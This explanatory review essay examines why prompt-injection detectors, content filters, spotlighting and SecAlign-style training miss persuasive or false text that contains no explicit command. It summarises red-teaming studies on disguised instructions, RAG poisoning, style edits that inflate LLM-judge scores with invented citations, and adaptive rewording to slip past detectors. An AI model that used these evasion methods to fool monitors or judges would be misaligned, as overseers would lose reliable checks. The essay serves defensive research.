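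An ordinary language model is an unreliable detector because it sometimes ignores an injected command and returns the key. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the detecting model to be *more* vulnerable. They alternated between searching for injected prompts that misled the user's assistant but still let the detecting model return the key, and adjusting that model so that it failed to return the key on those prompts but still returned it on clean text. Their detector, DataSentinel, had a false-positive rate near zero and missed at most 7% of the texts produced by existing attacks, all of which contained an injected task. Making the model more likely to follow commands doesn't help with a page that contains none, and the training on clean text teaches the model to return the key after ordinary prose.

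Liu and colleagues also describe a case close to the backup example, in which an attacker changes the assistant's answer but not its task. For example, a spammer may alter a post so that a spam filter labels it "non-spam". The attacker can do this by changing the data, without adding an instruction, and DataSentinel was less effective in such cases. Service B's owner also leaves the task unchanged, because the user asked for a recommendation and the assistant gives one. The comparison is imperfect because the difficult cases in that research involve text that an attacker has optimised against the detector, while Service B's paragraph is ordinary advertising that can pass without such optimisation.

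### Reading a change of task inside the model

While it processes a text, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, use them to detect task drift, which is a departure from the user's instructions caused by outside text. Their detector, TaskTracker, records the activations at the last token twice, first when the model has processed only the user's request $x_{\text{user}}$ and again when it has processed the request together with the retrieved document, $x$. The signal is the difference:

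$$\Delta(x) = \text{Act}(x) - \text{Act}(x_{\text{user}}).$$

The researchers strengthen the signal by wrapping the input in a prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The detector reads the activations before any output appears, so the model never has to write the list.

A simple classifier then converts the difference into a probability that the document contained an extra task, and the system flags the document if that probability exceeds a threshold. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the classifier on clean paragraphs and on paragraphs with an inserted task. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the classifier reached at least 0.99 on all six language models they tested.

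In one experiment, Abdelnabi and colleagues tested their detector on text without commands. They took documents with an inserted order to answer an extra question, then made clean versions that included the same kind of question and its answer as a natural part of the prose. One version might tell the model to name the capital of France, while the other says that the reader may be wondering what the capital is and that the answer is Paris. Using the middle and later layers of Phi-3 3.8B, a small Microsoft model, the detector told the two kinds apart with scores of 0.989 to 0.997, but with the earlier layers it scored only about 0.6. They rightly count this as a success, since a document that mentions a question isn't an attack. But it also means the detector is built to let information through and flag only orders.

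The model is asked to recommend a backup service, and reading the pages doesn't change that request. The difference between its activations before and after reading should look like that of any clean document, so the detector should pass Service B's page.

This prediction is less certain than the others. Wording that changes the assistant's recommendation must also change some activations, because the model computes its answer from them. But the classifier has learned to detect the change that an added task makes, and Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is still unclear what the activations capture. They took their clean training paragraphs from a Wikipedia-based question-answering collection, so sales copy might produce an unusual score for reasons unrelated to tasks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

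The researchers also suggest that subtle wording may not help an attacker much, because the model may miss a well-hidden instruction too. Some of their measurements fit this view. On Llama-3 8B, a second version of the detector measured how far the activations had moved. The average distance was 0.20 for clean documents, 0.67 for documents with a plainly worded injection, and 1.30 for those with an announced one. When the researchers had Mixtral 8x7B summarise chat logs full of instructions and emphatically told it not to follow them, the distance fell to the level of clean text.

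The argument is reasonable for commands, since a model is unlikely to follow a command it doesn't recognise. It fails for persuasion, which can work without the model recognising any instruction.

### Content filters and their lists of harms

A content filter such as Llama Guard 4, the version Meta's documentation now lists, is itself a language model. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a developer gives it a prompt containing a list of unsafe categories and the conversation to check. The model must output "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the verdict is unsafe, the violated categories on the second. It therefore flags text that matches a category on the list. The prompt template has places only for the user's messages and the assistant's replies, so a developer who wants to screen a web page has to present it as one of these.

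Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* defines 14 categories, including violent crimes, hate, sexual content, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. Four come closest to persuasion:

- Defamation covers statements that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.
- Elections covers factually incorrect information about how, when or where to vote.
- Non-violent crimes includes fraud and scams.
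- Specialised advice covers financial, medical or legal advice, and claims that dangerous objects or activities are safe.

The first two require a falsehood, so they exclude true text, however slanted. Nothing in Service B's paragraph is fraudulent, and recommending regular backups isn't financial, medical or legal advice, so Llama Guard 4 should label the paragraph "safe". A loaded page about a pension fund or a medicine might trigger the advice category, but because of its subject rather than its manipulation, since a neutral page giving the same advice could trigger it too.

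Llama Guard isn't built to find injected commands, and Meta refers developers to Prompt Guard 2 for that. When Li and Liu asked the older Llama Guard 3 to identify injections, it passed 99.7% of the harmless NotInject sentences, the best result in their comparison, but caught only 28.3% of the attacks. It raised few false alarms largely because it rarely flagged anything. Rai tested a small version of Llama Guard 3 on retrieved text, and it caught 43.7% of the injections while flagging 45.9% of the harmless passages, which is no better than chance.

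A developer can rewrite the category list, and could in principle add an entry for manipulative marketing, but the model would then have to apply a definition that Meta didn't train it on.

### Nothing hidden to find

The four kinds of injection detector check whether a text contains an instruction that competes with the user's, and content filters check for harms on a list. A persuasive true description contains neither. It supplies material for the user's task, just as an honest description would.

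Stricter settings wouldn't solve the problem. Lowering a detector's threshold makes it flag more texts that resemble commands, such as manuals, recipes and pages that mention cancelling a subscription. It would flag many of these before it flagged Service B's paragraph. Running several detectors together wouldn't help either, because they would all miss this paragraph for much the same reason.

Obfuscation and attacks on the detector itself cause a different kind of failure. The text contains a command, but the attacker has disguised it, for example with the unusual encodings and machine-optimised strings that Wang and colleagues catalogue. A better detector could decode such a text and find the command, but even a perfect detector of instructions would pass Service B's paragraph, because it contains no command.

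An experiment by Rai shows that a detector's success can depend closely on the presence of instructions. The detector Rai tested caught 99.4% of the injections in its own test set, but it flagged only two of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a collection of fluent passages that make false claims without giving commands. Before it was trained as a detector, the same small model had flagged 14.3% of those passages. Rai suggests that the training made the model better at detecting injected instructions but weakened a vaguer, more general tendency to flag suspicious text.

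Rai calls the result a limit of scope, not a failure to generalise, because the detector is meant to find instructions that conflict with the user's request. That description is fair, and it also applies to Prompt Guard 2, which defines an attack narrowly. Rai advises developers who worry about fabricated facts to add a separate check for factual consistency, but Service B's paragraph would pass that check too because it is accurate.

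## How often do detectors miss text without an explicit trigger?

The prediction that detectors would pass Service B's paragraph is based on how detectors are designed. Several research groups have also measured how often detectors miss text without an explicit trigger. Their results are easiest to interpret in order, from open commands to accurate text, because each kind of text gives a detector less to find than the one before.

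### A baseline from the open web

A detector might miss a disguised attack because it is bad at detecting attacks in general. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a baseline by measuring how well recent models find ordinary attacks. They gathered pages that a deployed browsing agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, kept those that contained an injected instruction, and made a clean copy of each. Together with examples from an older collection, this gave them 9,175 pairs of test pages. Sixteen models received one page at a time and decided whether it contained a prompt injection.

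OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best among the general-purpose models. Its accuracy and false-positive rate imply that it missed only 3% to 4% of attacked pages, depending on page format, but it flagged 14% to 15% of clean ones. If one page in a hundred carried an attack, GPT-6 Astra would raise about 15 false alarms for every attack it caught. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of clean pages but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the attacks. A much smaller detector that Chen and colleagues trained on their paired pages beat both models on HTML pages, missing about 2% of attacks and flagging 1.35% of clean pages.

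So current models can find most injected instructions on real web pages. But the researchers labelled 37,095 of the 38,675 injections in the full collection as explicit, 1,182 as indirect and 398 as stealthy. The overall rates therefore mostly measure how well models detect explicit commands.

The selection method also kept out accurate text. The agent's own classifier or a list of text patterns had already flagged most of the candidate pages as suspicious. Three models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task, and the page needed four of the six votes to be included. A product page with loaded but accurate wording would fail that test, and an attack that the first classifier missed would seldom reach the vote.

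### Instructions in professional prose

Pai measured the effect of removing command words from an instruction. The experiment used 45 tasks, 15 each in finance, law and general question answering. Each task had a clean document of 200 to 400 words and a wrong answer that the attacker wanted. The open attacks used 20 stock phrasings, such as override commands and false claims of authority. For the disguised attacks, a language model wrote three versions per task in the document's vocabulary and tone, which gave 135 trials.

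The detector was a general-purpose language model that had seen three labelled examples of open attacks and two clean documents. It gave a verdict, a level of confidence and a one-sentence reason. Pai defines the camouflage detection gap as

$$\text{CDG} = \text{IDR}_{\text{static}} - \text{IDR}_{\text{camouflage}},$$

where IDR, the injection detection rate, is the share of attacked texts that the detector flags. "Static" refers to the open attacks and "camouflage" to the disguised ones.

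Llama 3.1 8B detected 93.8% of the open attacks and 9.7% of the disguised ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 100% and 55.6%. Whenever either model caught a disguised attack, it also caught the matching open one. For both models, the gap was widest in the legal documents, where formulaic clauses may help hide the attack.

Llama labelled 118 of its 122 missed texts clean with high confidence, and Gemini did so for 58 of its 60. Their correct detections came with high confidence too. A developer therefore couldn't catch most of these misses by sending only the uncertain cases to a person.

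Llama flagged 16.7% of the first versions of the disguised attacks but only 4.2% of the third. Pai thinks the first versions sometimes kept slightly imperative phrasing, which would suggest that Llama recognises the form of a command more than its purpose.

Pai then added one example of a disguised attack from each of the three fields to the detector's prompt. Gemini's detection of disguised attacks rose from 54.8% to 90.4%, while Llama's rose only from 11.1% to 19.4%. (The starting points differ slightly from the main results because Pai measured them in a separate experiment.) Neither model became noticeably worse at catching open attacks. Gemini could apparently already recognise disguised instructions, but the original prompt hadn't told it to count them as attacks.

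This is good news for anyone defending against disguised instructions, but Pai gives no false-positive rate, so the better detector may also have flagged more honest analysis. The added examples also came from the same three fields as the test, so the detector may miss attacks on other subjects. The remedy would help less with Service B's page, because that page doesn't dictate a conclusion that a capable model could notice.

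Llama Guard 3 caught 11.1% of the open attacks and none of the disguised ones. The result for disguised attacks is less certain than the others because Pai hadn't saved the original texts and tested the filter on representative substitutes.

Classifiers built to find injections can fail in the same way. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three of them on a harmlessly worded instruction inside an ordinary document. Both sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 gave it almost no chance of being an attack (0.005 for the larger model and 0.003 for the smaller). The second version of ProtectAI's detector scored the instruction at 0.523 on its own but only 0.070 inside the document. *Confidently Wrong* concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content, which a mild instruction doesn't have.

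Prompt Guard 2 gave the instruction a score near zero whatever text surrounded it, as one would expect from Meta's narrow definition of an attack. ProtectAI's classifier detected something suspicious in the bare instruction but missed it when coherent prose surrounded it.

The disguise also changed how often an agent followed the instructions. When Llama acted as the agent in Pai's experiment, it followed 11.8% of the disguised instructions and 18.9% of the open ones, so the disguise that got past the detector also made the attack less effective. Gemini, the better detector, followed more instructions of both kinds: 65.9% of the disguised ones and 55.4% of the open ones. For Gemini, the disguise made the attack both harder to detect and more likely to succeed.

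### One refund, two ways to inflate it

Pai's disguised texts contained both an argument and a demand, so it is hard to tell which one a detector would need to find. An Amazon benchmark, described in *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), separates the two more cleanly. It has 90 cases in which an agent does routine work, such as settling a dispute between a buyer and a seller. In one case, the platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99 and can write text that the agent will read.

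The buyer can ask for $1,074.99 outright or falsely state that it is the authorised amount. The buyer can also misrepresent the refund policy, what the system allows, what will happen if the agent pays less, or what the displayed figure includes. Within each case, the researchers changed only the planted text and kept the task, the attacker, the place where the text appears and the harmful outcome the same.

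The researchers gave the planted texts to a detector based on DeepSeek V3.2, which read the item containing the attack but not the user's request. It caught 98.9% of the texts that stated the attacker's goal directly and 66.3% of those that made a false claim about the current situation. After the researchers reworded the texts to evade this detector, the rates fell to 74.3% and 31.9%. The detector missed more of the false claims both times, so the difference doesn't depend on a few obvious phrasings.

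The same pattern appeared in working agents. The researchers tested a defence called DRIFT, in which a language model removes suspicious passages from a tool's output before the agent reads it. With GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the direct demands, but only 26% to 34% of the false claims about the situation or the meaning of a displayed value.

Removing the explicit demand made attacks harder for the DRIFT defence to stop. Across five models with no defence, direct demands succeeded in 15.0% of trials and false claims about the situation in 18.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. With DRIFT, demands succeeded in 2.4% of trials and false claims in 12.1%. A developer who tested DRIFT only on demands would greatly overestimate its protection.

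Rewording helped the attacker less than one would expect from the detection rates. In a follow-up with four of the models, false claims about the state of affairs succeeded against DRIFT in 12.2% of trials before the rewording and 9.8% after it. The researchers had reworded the texts to get past a different detector, so the changes may not have helped against DRIFT. Milder wording may also be less persuasive to an agent.

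All these attacks conflict with a record that the agent can look up. This makes the benchmark well controlled but limits how far its results apply to Service B. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues define an injection as an attempt to influence a decision that the source has no authority to determine, and they include only cases where the user's request fixes the right answer or names a source for it. There is no record of which of two identical backup services an assistant should recommend, so Service B's paragraph would fall outside the benchmark.

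### False claims and a narrow question

In document retrieval, a false claim can carry even fewer signs of an attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one planted passage per question. The passage asserts that the correct answer is out of date and that newer evidence supports a false one. One version follows a fixed pattern, and the other is a more fluent text that a language model derives from the first. Neither version tells the model answering the question to do anything.

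The researchers chose 100 questions from each of three public collections and had the system retrieve five passages per question. GPT-4o-mini checked each passage for explicit instructions. The system discarded the passages it flagged and answered from the rest.

On Natural Questions, a collection of questions based on Google searches, the detector caught 95% of ordinary injected commands but 10% of the CorruptRAG passages. On the other two collections, it caught 96% and 83% of the commands and none of the CorruptRAG passages. After filtering, ordinary injected commands produced the attacker's answer for about 5% or 6% of the questions, compared with 92% to 98% for CorruptRAG.

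These miss rates of 90% to 100% are much higher than the Amazon detector's 33.7%, although both concern false claims. A likely reason is that the detectors had to answer different questions. DeepSeek V3.2 had to look for instructions *or other manipulative insertions* that didn't fit the surrounding item. GPT-4o-mini had to look only for explicit instructions, and the passages contained none, so "no" was the correct answer. The models and texts also differ, so the question may not explain the whole gap, but much of CorruptRAG's success against GPT-4o-mini seems to come from the narrow question. Rai's small detector, which missed nearly all the false passages it read, had been trained on a similarly narrow question.

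The paper's figures for false alarms are harder to use. The paper reports a true negative rate of about 80% in the CorruptRAG trials, which would mean that the detector flagged a fifth of the clean passages. Yet the rate was 99% in the trials with ordinary injections, where most of the clean passages should have been the same. The 80% may instead be the share of clean passages among those the detector passed. That share would be 80% for a detector that flagged nothing, because four of every five retrieved passages were clean.

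### Changing the style of an answer

The next experiment is closer to stylistic manipulation because it involves editing a finished text with the aim of preserving its meaning. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) attacked LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Developers use these judges to rank chatbots and select training data, and some researchers use them to review papers. The attack, BITE, edits an answer's style, checks the new score, and learns over 25 rounds which edits raise a particular judge's scores.

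The edits include adding emojis or formatting, converting the answer to structured data, lengthening it without adding information, and giving it a cheerful tone. The mean score for answers in AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot questions, rose from 6.35 to 8.55 on a scale from 1 to 9. Across the tests, the attack succeeded in 65% to about 96% of cases. Success meant a gain of at least one point or a reversed verdict in a comparison with another answer. The attack also worked on factual questions, where style should matter least.

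Some of this gain may not come from deception. On AlpacaEval's factual questions, a single rewrite for clarity raised scores by 1.38 points, and repeated rewriting under the same 25-round limit raised them by 1.86. Randomly chosen style edits raised them by 2.73 points, and BITE raised them by 2.85. Better writing and keeping the best of many scores could account for up to about two thirds of BITE's improvement. Using style edits instead of rewriting for clarity explains most of the rest, and learning which edits suit the judge adds little here.

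Yang and colleagues also ran an OpenAI detector that uses a language model to find prompt injections. It flagged every ordinary injection but none of the answers that BITE had edited, which contained no instruction. At first sight, this 100% miss rate is the clearest measurement of the problem.

But not all the edits preserved the facts. The authority edit adds an invented book citation, and the bandwagon edit invents popular support, for instance by claiming that most earlier evaluators gave the answer full marks. The distraction edit adds an irrelevant detail. GPT-5 rated how well each edit kept the original meaning, where 1 is perfect. Structured data and extra length scored 1.000, formatting 0.991, cheerful tone 0.887 and authority 0.717. The bandwagon edit scored 0.940, which seems too high because it adds a made-up statistic about the answer's quality.

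The detection results combine all the edits, including those that added false claims. This matters less for the miss rate than for the attack's success, because a detector that missed every edited answer must also have missed any whose edits changed only the format or length. The evidence that edits without false claims raise scores is indirect. In a statistical analysis, longer answers and more italics were associated with higher scores from all five judges, and neither change requires a false claim. The analysis doesn't establish how large the gain would have been without the invented citations and ratings.

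The researchers also tried to correct the scores instead of detecting the edits. This technique, style control, uses a regression to estimate how much each surface feature $f_j$, such as length or the number of headings, contributes to a judge's score $S$. It then subtracts the estimated contribution:

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = S - \sum_j \beta_j f_j.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight the judge appears to give to feature $j$. The correction barely changed the mean score of the edited AlpacaEval answers, which went from 8.55 to 8.57. A more flexible, non-linear version gave 8.48. The researchers infer that BITE exploits subtler preferences than the correction can measure. That is plausible but a little surprising, given how consistently length correlated with higher scores in their other analysis.

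A second language model did no better when it checked the judge's explanations for signs that style had influenced the score. On AlpacaEval, it flagged about 80% of the explanations for both edited and unedited answers. On a harder set of questions, it flagged 2.8% of the explanations for edited answers and 6.4% of those for unedited ones. Its verdicts didn't help identify the edited answers in either set.

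### Detection by type of edit

*SCI-Defense* (2026) reports separate detection rates for each type of edit to web pages and product texts rewritten to rank higher in AI search tools. These rates can show whether a detector reacts to tone or only to added material. The paper's detector looks for persuasion aimed at the ranking model, not for instructions, so it should have a better chance than the detectors above of catching text without an explicit trigger.

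At this setting, the detector flagged 69.8% of the texts with added quotations, 12.7% of those with added source citations and 2.7% of those with added statistics. It flagged 2.1% of the texts rewritten in a more authoritative tone, which is almost the same as the 1.3% to 2.1% it flagged among rewrites that the paper treats as legitimate changes of style, such as more fluent or simpler prose.

The detector missed these texts partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep false alarms on honest texts to 1.4% or less, which let borderline cases pass. The underlying scores contained more information than the final verdicts. The detector flagged only one in eight texts with added citations, but a randomly chosen one scored higher than an honest text about 95% of the time. A lower threshold would catch many more of them. It would help much less with texts in an authoritative tone, which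 scored higher than honest texts 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 97.9% miss rate for authoritative tone is the closest of these measurements to a test of stylistic manipulation. It isn't a pure test, because a rewriter who tries to sound authoritative may also strengthen a page's claims, for example by changing "may help" to "helps". Quotations and citations are easier to find because they are visible on the page, but honest writers also have good reasons to include them.

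### Comparing the miss rates

The table lists the main results roughly in order from open commands to changes of style. The rates come from different texts and detector prompts, so a difference in rates between two studies doesn't necessarily mean that one detector is better.

| Study | Detector | Instruction in the text? | False claim in the text? | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, nearly always open | Not recorded | 3–4% |
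| Zhang, Bertran and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes, a stated goal | Not necessarily | 1.1%, or 25.7% after rewording |
| Pai | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes, disguised | Often | 44.4% |
| Pai | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes, disguised | Often | 90.3% |
| Pai | Llama Guard 3 | Yes, disguised | Often | 100%, on substitute texts |
| Zhang, Bertran and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Usually not | Yes, about the current state | 33.7%, or 68.1% after rewording |
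| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | No | Yes | 90–100% |
| Yang and colleagues | OpenAI's injection detector | No | In some edits | 100% |
| *SCI-Defense* | Its own manipulation detector | No | Not by design | 97.9%, for authoritative tone |

Several of the worst results come from small or old models. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini are far behind the models that a well-funded developer would use at the end of 2026. Gemini's improvement when given three extra examples suggests that stronger models could do much better on disguised instructions. The frontier results from Chen and colleagues don't show how well those models detect manipulation in accurate text, because the attacks they tested contain instructions. None of the studies in the table tested a frontier model as a detector on text that was both loaded and strictly true.

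The researchers also chose the attacks, which can make a miss rate too high or too low. Pai's language model wrote its texts to avoid the signs that the detector could recognize. An ordinary attacker might be less careful, but a determined one might do more. In one experiment with a Gemini agent, Chen and colleagues' detector blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages. When they let the attacker revise the text after each failure, up to 64 attempts in all, attacks got past the detector and succeeded on 82.8% of the tasks. A low miss rate on a fixed set of texts is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform against an attacker who can keep trying.

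Misses are also harder to define when the text is accurate. A detector that passes Service B's paragraph has made an error only if there is a defensible reason to call the paragraph manipulation. *BrowseSafe++* pairs each attacked page with a clean version, which suggests a way to test this. Researchers could pair a plain page with a loaded one that states the same facts, confirm that the loaded page changes an assistant's recommendation, and measure how often a detector flags each.

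## Do delimiters and "treat this as data" rules help?

A detector has to classify each page as an attack or not. Developers can avoid that step by treating all outside text alike, including pages that look harmless, such as Service B's. They mark the text, or train the model to recognise it, so that the model processes it without following instructions in it.

### Marking the outside text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three forms of marking:

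- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads.

With delimiters, datamarking and encoding alike, the system prompt explains how the text is marked and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. The tests used 1,000 documents, each containing an open command to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the command in roughly 50% to 60% of trials. A rule against taking instructions from the document made almost no difference by itself, but delimiters halved the rate. When the task was to summarise the document, datamarking cut the rate to about 3% and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo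 much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well.

Google DeepMind's version of such marking, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), inserts a special token every eight characters. The researchers found that this helps mainly by breaking up the tokens of trigger phrases, and that the model can still summarise the text about as well as before. Service B's paragraph has no trigger phrase, so the main benefit doesn't apply to it.

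Sandwiching means repeating the user's task after the outside text. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version that repeats it after every tool response. In *Heads of Security* (2026), sandwiching cut the success rate of simple injected commands against a Llama model from 46% to 10%, but a more forceful version still succeeded 59% of the time.

### Training a model to keep instructions and data apart

Marking relies on the model to respect the marks, so researchers also train models to do so. StruQ reserves special tokens for trusted commands and untrusted data, and trains the model to follow only the trusted field, as *LocalAlign* (2026) summarises it. SecAlign goes further and trains on pairs of good and bad responses. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) sets out the procedure for a later version, SecAlign++:

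1. Take an ordinary training example, which has an instruction and some data, and insert a random second instruction into the data.
2. Have the undefended model write a response $y_w$ that follows the real instruction and a response $y_l$ that follows the inserted one.
3. Adjust the model to prefer $y_w$ by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

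Here $x$ is the whole input, $\pi_\theta$ gives a response's probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it under the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, scales the comparison. The loss falls as $y_w$ becomes more likely relative to $y_l$. The inserted instruction comes at the start of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%, so the model can't succeed just by ignoring the last sentence.

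The two responses differ in which instruction they follow. The procedure doesn't penalise a response for accepting the data's claims too readily, so it doesn't train the model to discount Service B's praise of itself.

Vendors also train models to prioritize instructions by source, a ranking usually called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a training dataset for improving how well frontier models follow this hierarchy.

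The training can work very well against commands. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, inserted questions and commands into 1,168 documents. SecAlign reduced the share that Llama 3.1 8B acted on from 49.1% to 0.7%, and the share for Llama 3.3 70B from 52.2% to 0.7%. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign reduced the success rate of immediate commands from 18.7% to zero. It still failed in 11.8% of cases where a harmless later message from the user triggered the command, a pattern its training hadn't covered. The training hadn't covered tool-using agents either, and a SecAlign-trained agent in *The Framing Gap* (2026) leaked a secret in 32.5% of trials.

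This protection can also make a model ignore text it should use as data. In one of Hermon and colleagues' tasks, a model must list the universities in a document that contains an inserted question about which state Stanford is in. A model that replies "California" has obeyed the inserted text, one that adds Stanford to its list has used the text as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it. SecAlign raised the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B ignored the inserted text from 7.7% to 26.1%.

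The experiment doesn't show that SecAlign would make a model ignore sales copy, because all the inserted texts were questions or commands. Ignoring sales copy might help against persuasion, but the assistant might also miss the storage and encryption details that the user needs.

### Obeying only the user

All these methods aim at the same guarantee: the model does the user's task on the data, and does no task that it finds in the data. Let $s$ be the user's request, $d$ a plain page, and $M(s,d)$ the model's answer. The guarantee says that the model carries out $s$ and nothing that $d$ might command. Protection from stylistic manipulation would need something else. If $d'$ is a loaded page with the same facts as $d$, it would need

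$$M(s,d') = M(s,d).$$

A model can keep the guarantee perfectly and still break this equation.

The backup assistant does that if Service B's wording sways it. It obeys only the user, and it has to use both pages as evidence to make the recommendation. Repeating the request after the pages wouldn't help, because the request makes the praise relevant. Encoding the pages wouldn't help either, because the assistant would decode them and read the same paragraph.

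Better separation could even give loaded text more influence, because text such as a persuasive product page takes effect when the model uses it as data. SecAlign made Llama 3.1 8B ignore more text, but it also raised the share of cases in which the model used the inserted text as data from 50.2% to 67.0%. Hermon and colleagues rightly count this as an improvement, since a translator or editor must not drop sentences that look like commands.

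Marking text as untrusted may also fail to make a model more sceptical of it. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, had models grade answers to maths problems. The attacker's submissions contained no solution. They typically repeated the desired verdict and either claimed that somebody had already verified the answer or impersonated an authority, so they contained false claims and sometimes commands. The researchers expected fewer attacks to succeed if they presented the submission as a tool result, the kind of message with the least authority in the instruction hierarchy.

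Instead, the attacks' success rate rose from 75% to 97% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 57% to 91% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Across three grading tasks and seven models, the tool format was clearly worse in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly better in one. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn in training to treat tools as a source of truth. If so, a model may be more likely to believe the claims in a web page that arrives through a search tool, even though it isn't supposed to follow the page's instructions.

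### Tests on text without commands

Two studies from 2026 tested these defences on text without commands, though in both cases the text was false. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, planted documents among the search results of research agents. The aim was to make the agent output a harmful response that had nothing to do with the question. Their own attack leads the agent through a series of planted documents to one that dictates the output. It uses open commands and an invented person, so it is far from true text. The older attacks they ran for comparison are more useful here, because some give commands and others only make false claims. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts:

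| Attack | Planted text | No defence | Sandwiching | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Open command | 18% | 2% | 1% |
| Combined | Open commands | 30% | 7% | 6% |
| PoisonedRAG | False claims | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| PARADOX | False claims | 7% | 2% | 7% |
| KidnapRAG | Open commands and false claims | 39% | 28% | 28% |

The delimiting form of spotlighting stopped most of the simple commands but had no effect on the false claims. Sandwiching made one of the two false-claim attacks succeed less often. The low success rates for false claims aren't reassuring, because the attacks aimed for an absurd answer that a passage could hardly make believable.

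The share of questions the agent answered correctly is a better measure of the harm. Qwen got 68% right with no attack and 44% with PoisonedRAG's passages in the results. Sandwiching left accuracy at 44%, and spotlighting raised it to 54%. For the other three models, spotlighting changed accuracy under this attack by no more than two percentage points. Some of the lost accuracy may come from planted passages displacing useful ones, which marking would not correct.

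*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning in the system prompt against real biomedical documents rewritten to support false answers in fluent, professional prose, without commands. The warning told GPT-4o mini to ignore embedded instructions, be wary of odd formatting, and prefer documents that were consistent and agreed with established facts. When the system retrieved the false document, the model adopted its answer 78.3% of the time without the warning and 73.1% with it. The warning made even less difference to PoisonedRAG's false passages, which succeeded 56.3% of the time without it and 55.6% with it.

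The warning prompt was weak against everything, at least with this small, older model. It reduced the success of open commands only from 38.9% to 34.6%, although it told the model outright to ignore them. This weakens the explanation Chen, He and colleagues give for the small drop with their own documents, which is that well-written prose gives the model no anomaly to detect. The result doesn't show that fluent text is especially resistant to warnings.

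### Do critical-reading prompts help stronger models more?

Gros and Gleave's experiment gives a partial answer, because they also tried a prompt warning the grader that the submission was untrusted and might try to manipulate the verdict. An attacking model searched separately for texts that worked against each prompt, so the attacks could adapt to the warning. The table gives attack success rates for maths answers, which the grader compared with a reference answer, and for open-ended answers, which it scored for quality from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as a successful attack.

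| Model | Maths, no warning | Maths, warning | Open-ended, no warning | Open-ended, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 65% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 80% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 52% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 52% | 36% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8b | 91% | 81% | 42% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-26b | 26% | 34% | 37% | 52% |

(The researchers excluded Haiku's open-ended scores because it often used the wrong output format.)

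The warning helped the larger OpenAI and Anthropic models much more than the smaller ones on maths, and it almost completely protected GPT-5.4. This is the best evidence that critical-reading prompts become more useful as models improve. The advantage disappeared on open-ended answers. The small increases in success rates there may be noise, since the rates varied widely between attack searches, but there is no sign of a general benefit.

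This is probably because a suspicious maths grader can compare the submission with the reference answer and see that it contains no solution, while a suspicious judge of quality has nothing comparable to check. Choosing between two backup services is more like judging quality, because the user has no reference answer and every statement on Service B's page would pass a fact-check.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, came closer to testing wording alone by adding persuasive sentences to incorrect maths solutions without changing the mathematics. Some of the sentences were false claims, such as that an expert had validated the solution. Others flattered the grader or mentioned the effort behind the work, which is no evidence that the answer is right. Appeals to effort raised the average score in 23 of 24 combinations of model and test set, but by an average of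 only 2.3% in those cases, or less than a tenth of a point on a typical score of 3.5 out of 5. These appeals also asked the grader to take the effort into account, so they were partly style and partly a disguised instruction.

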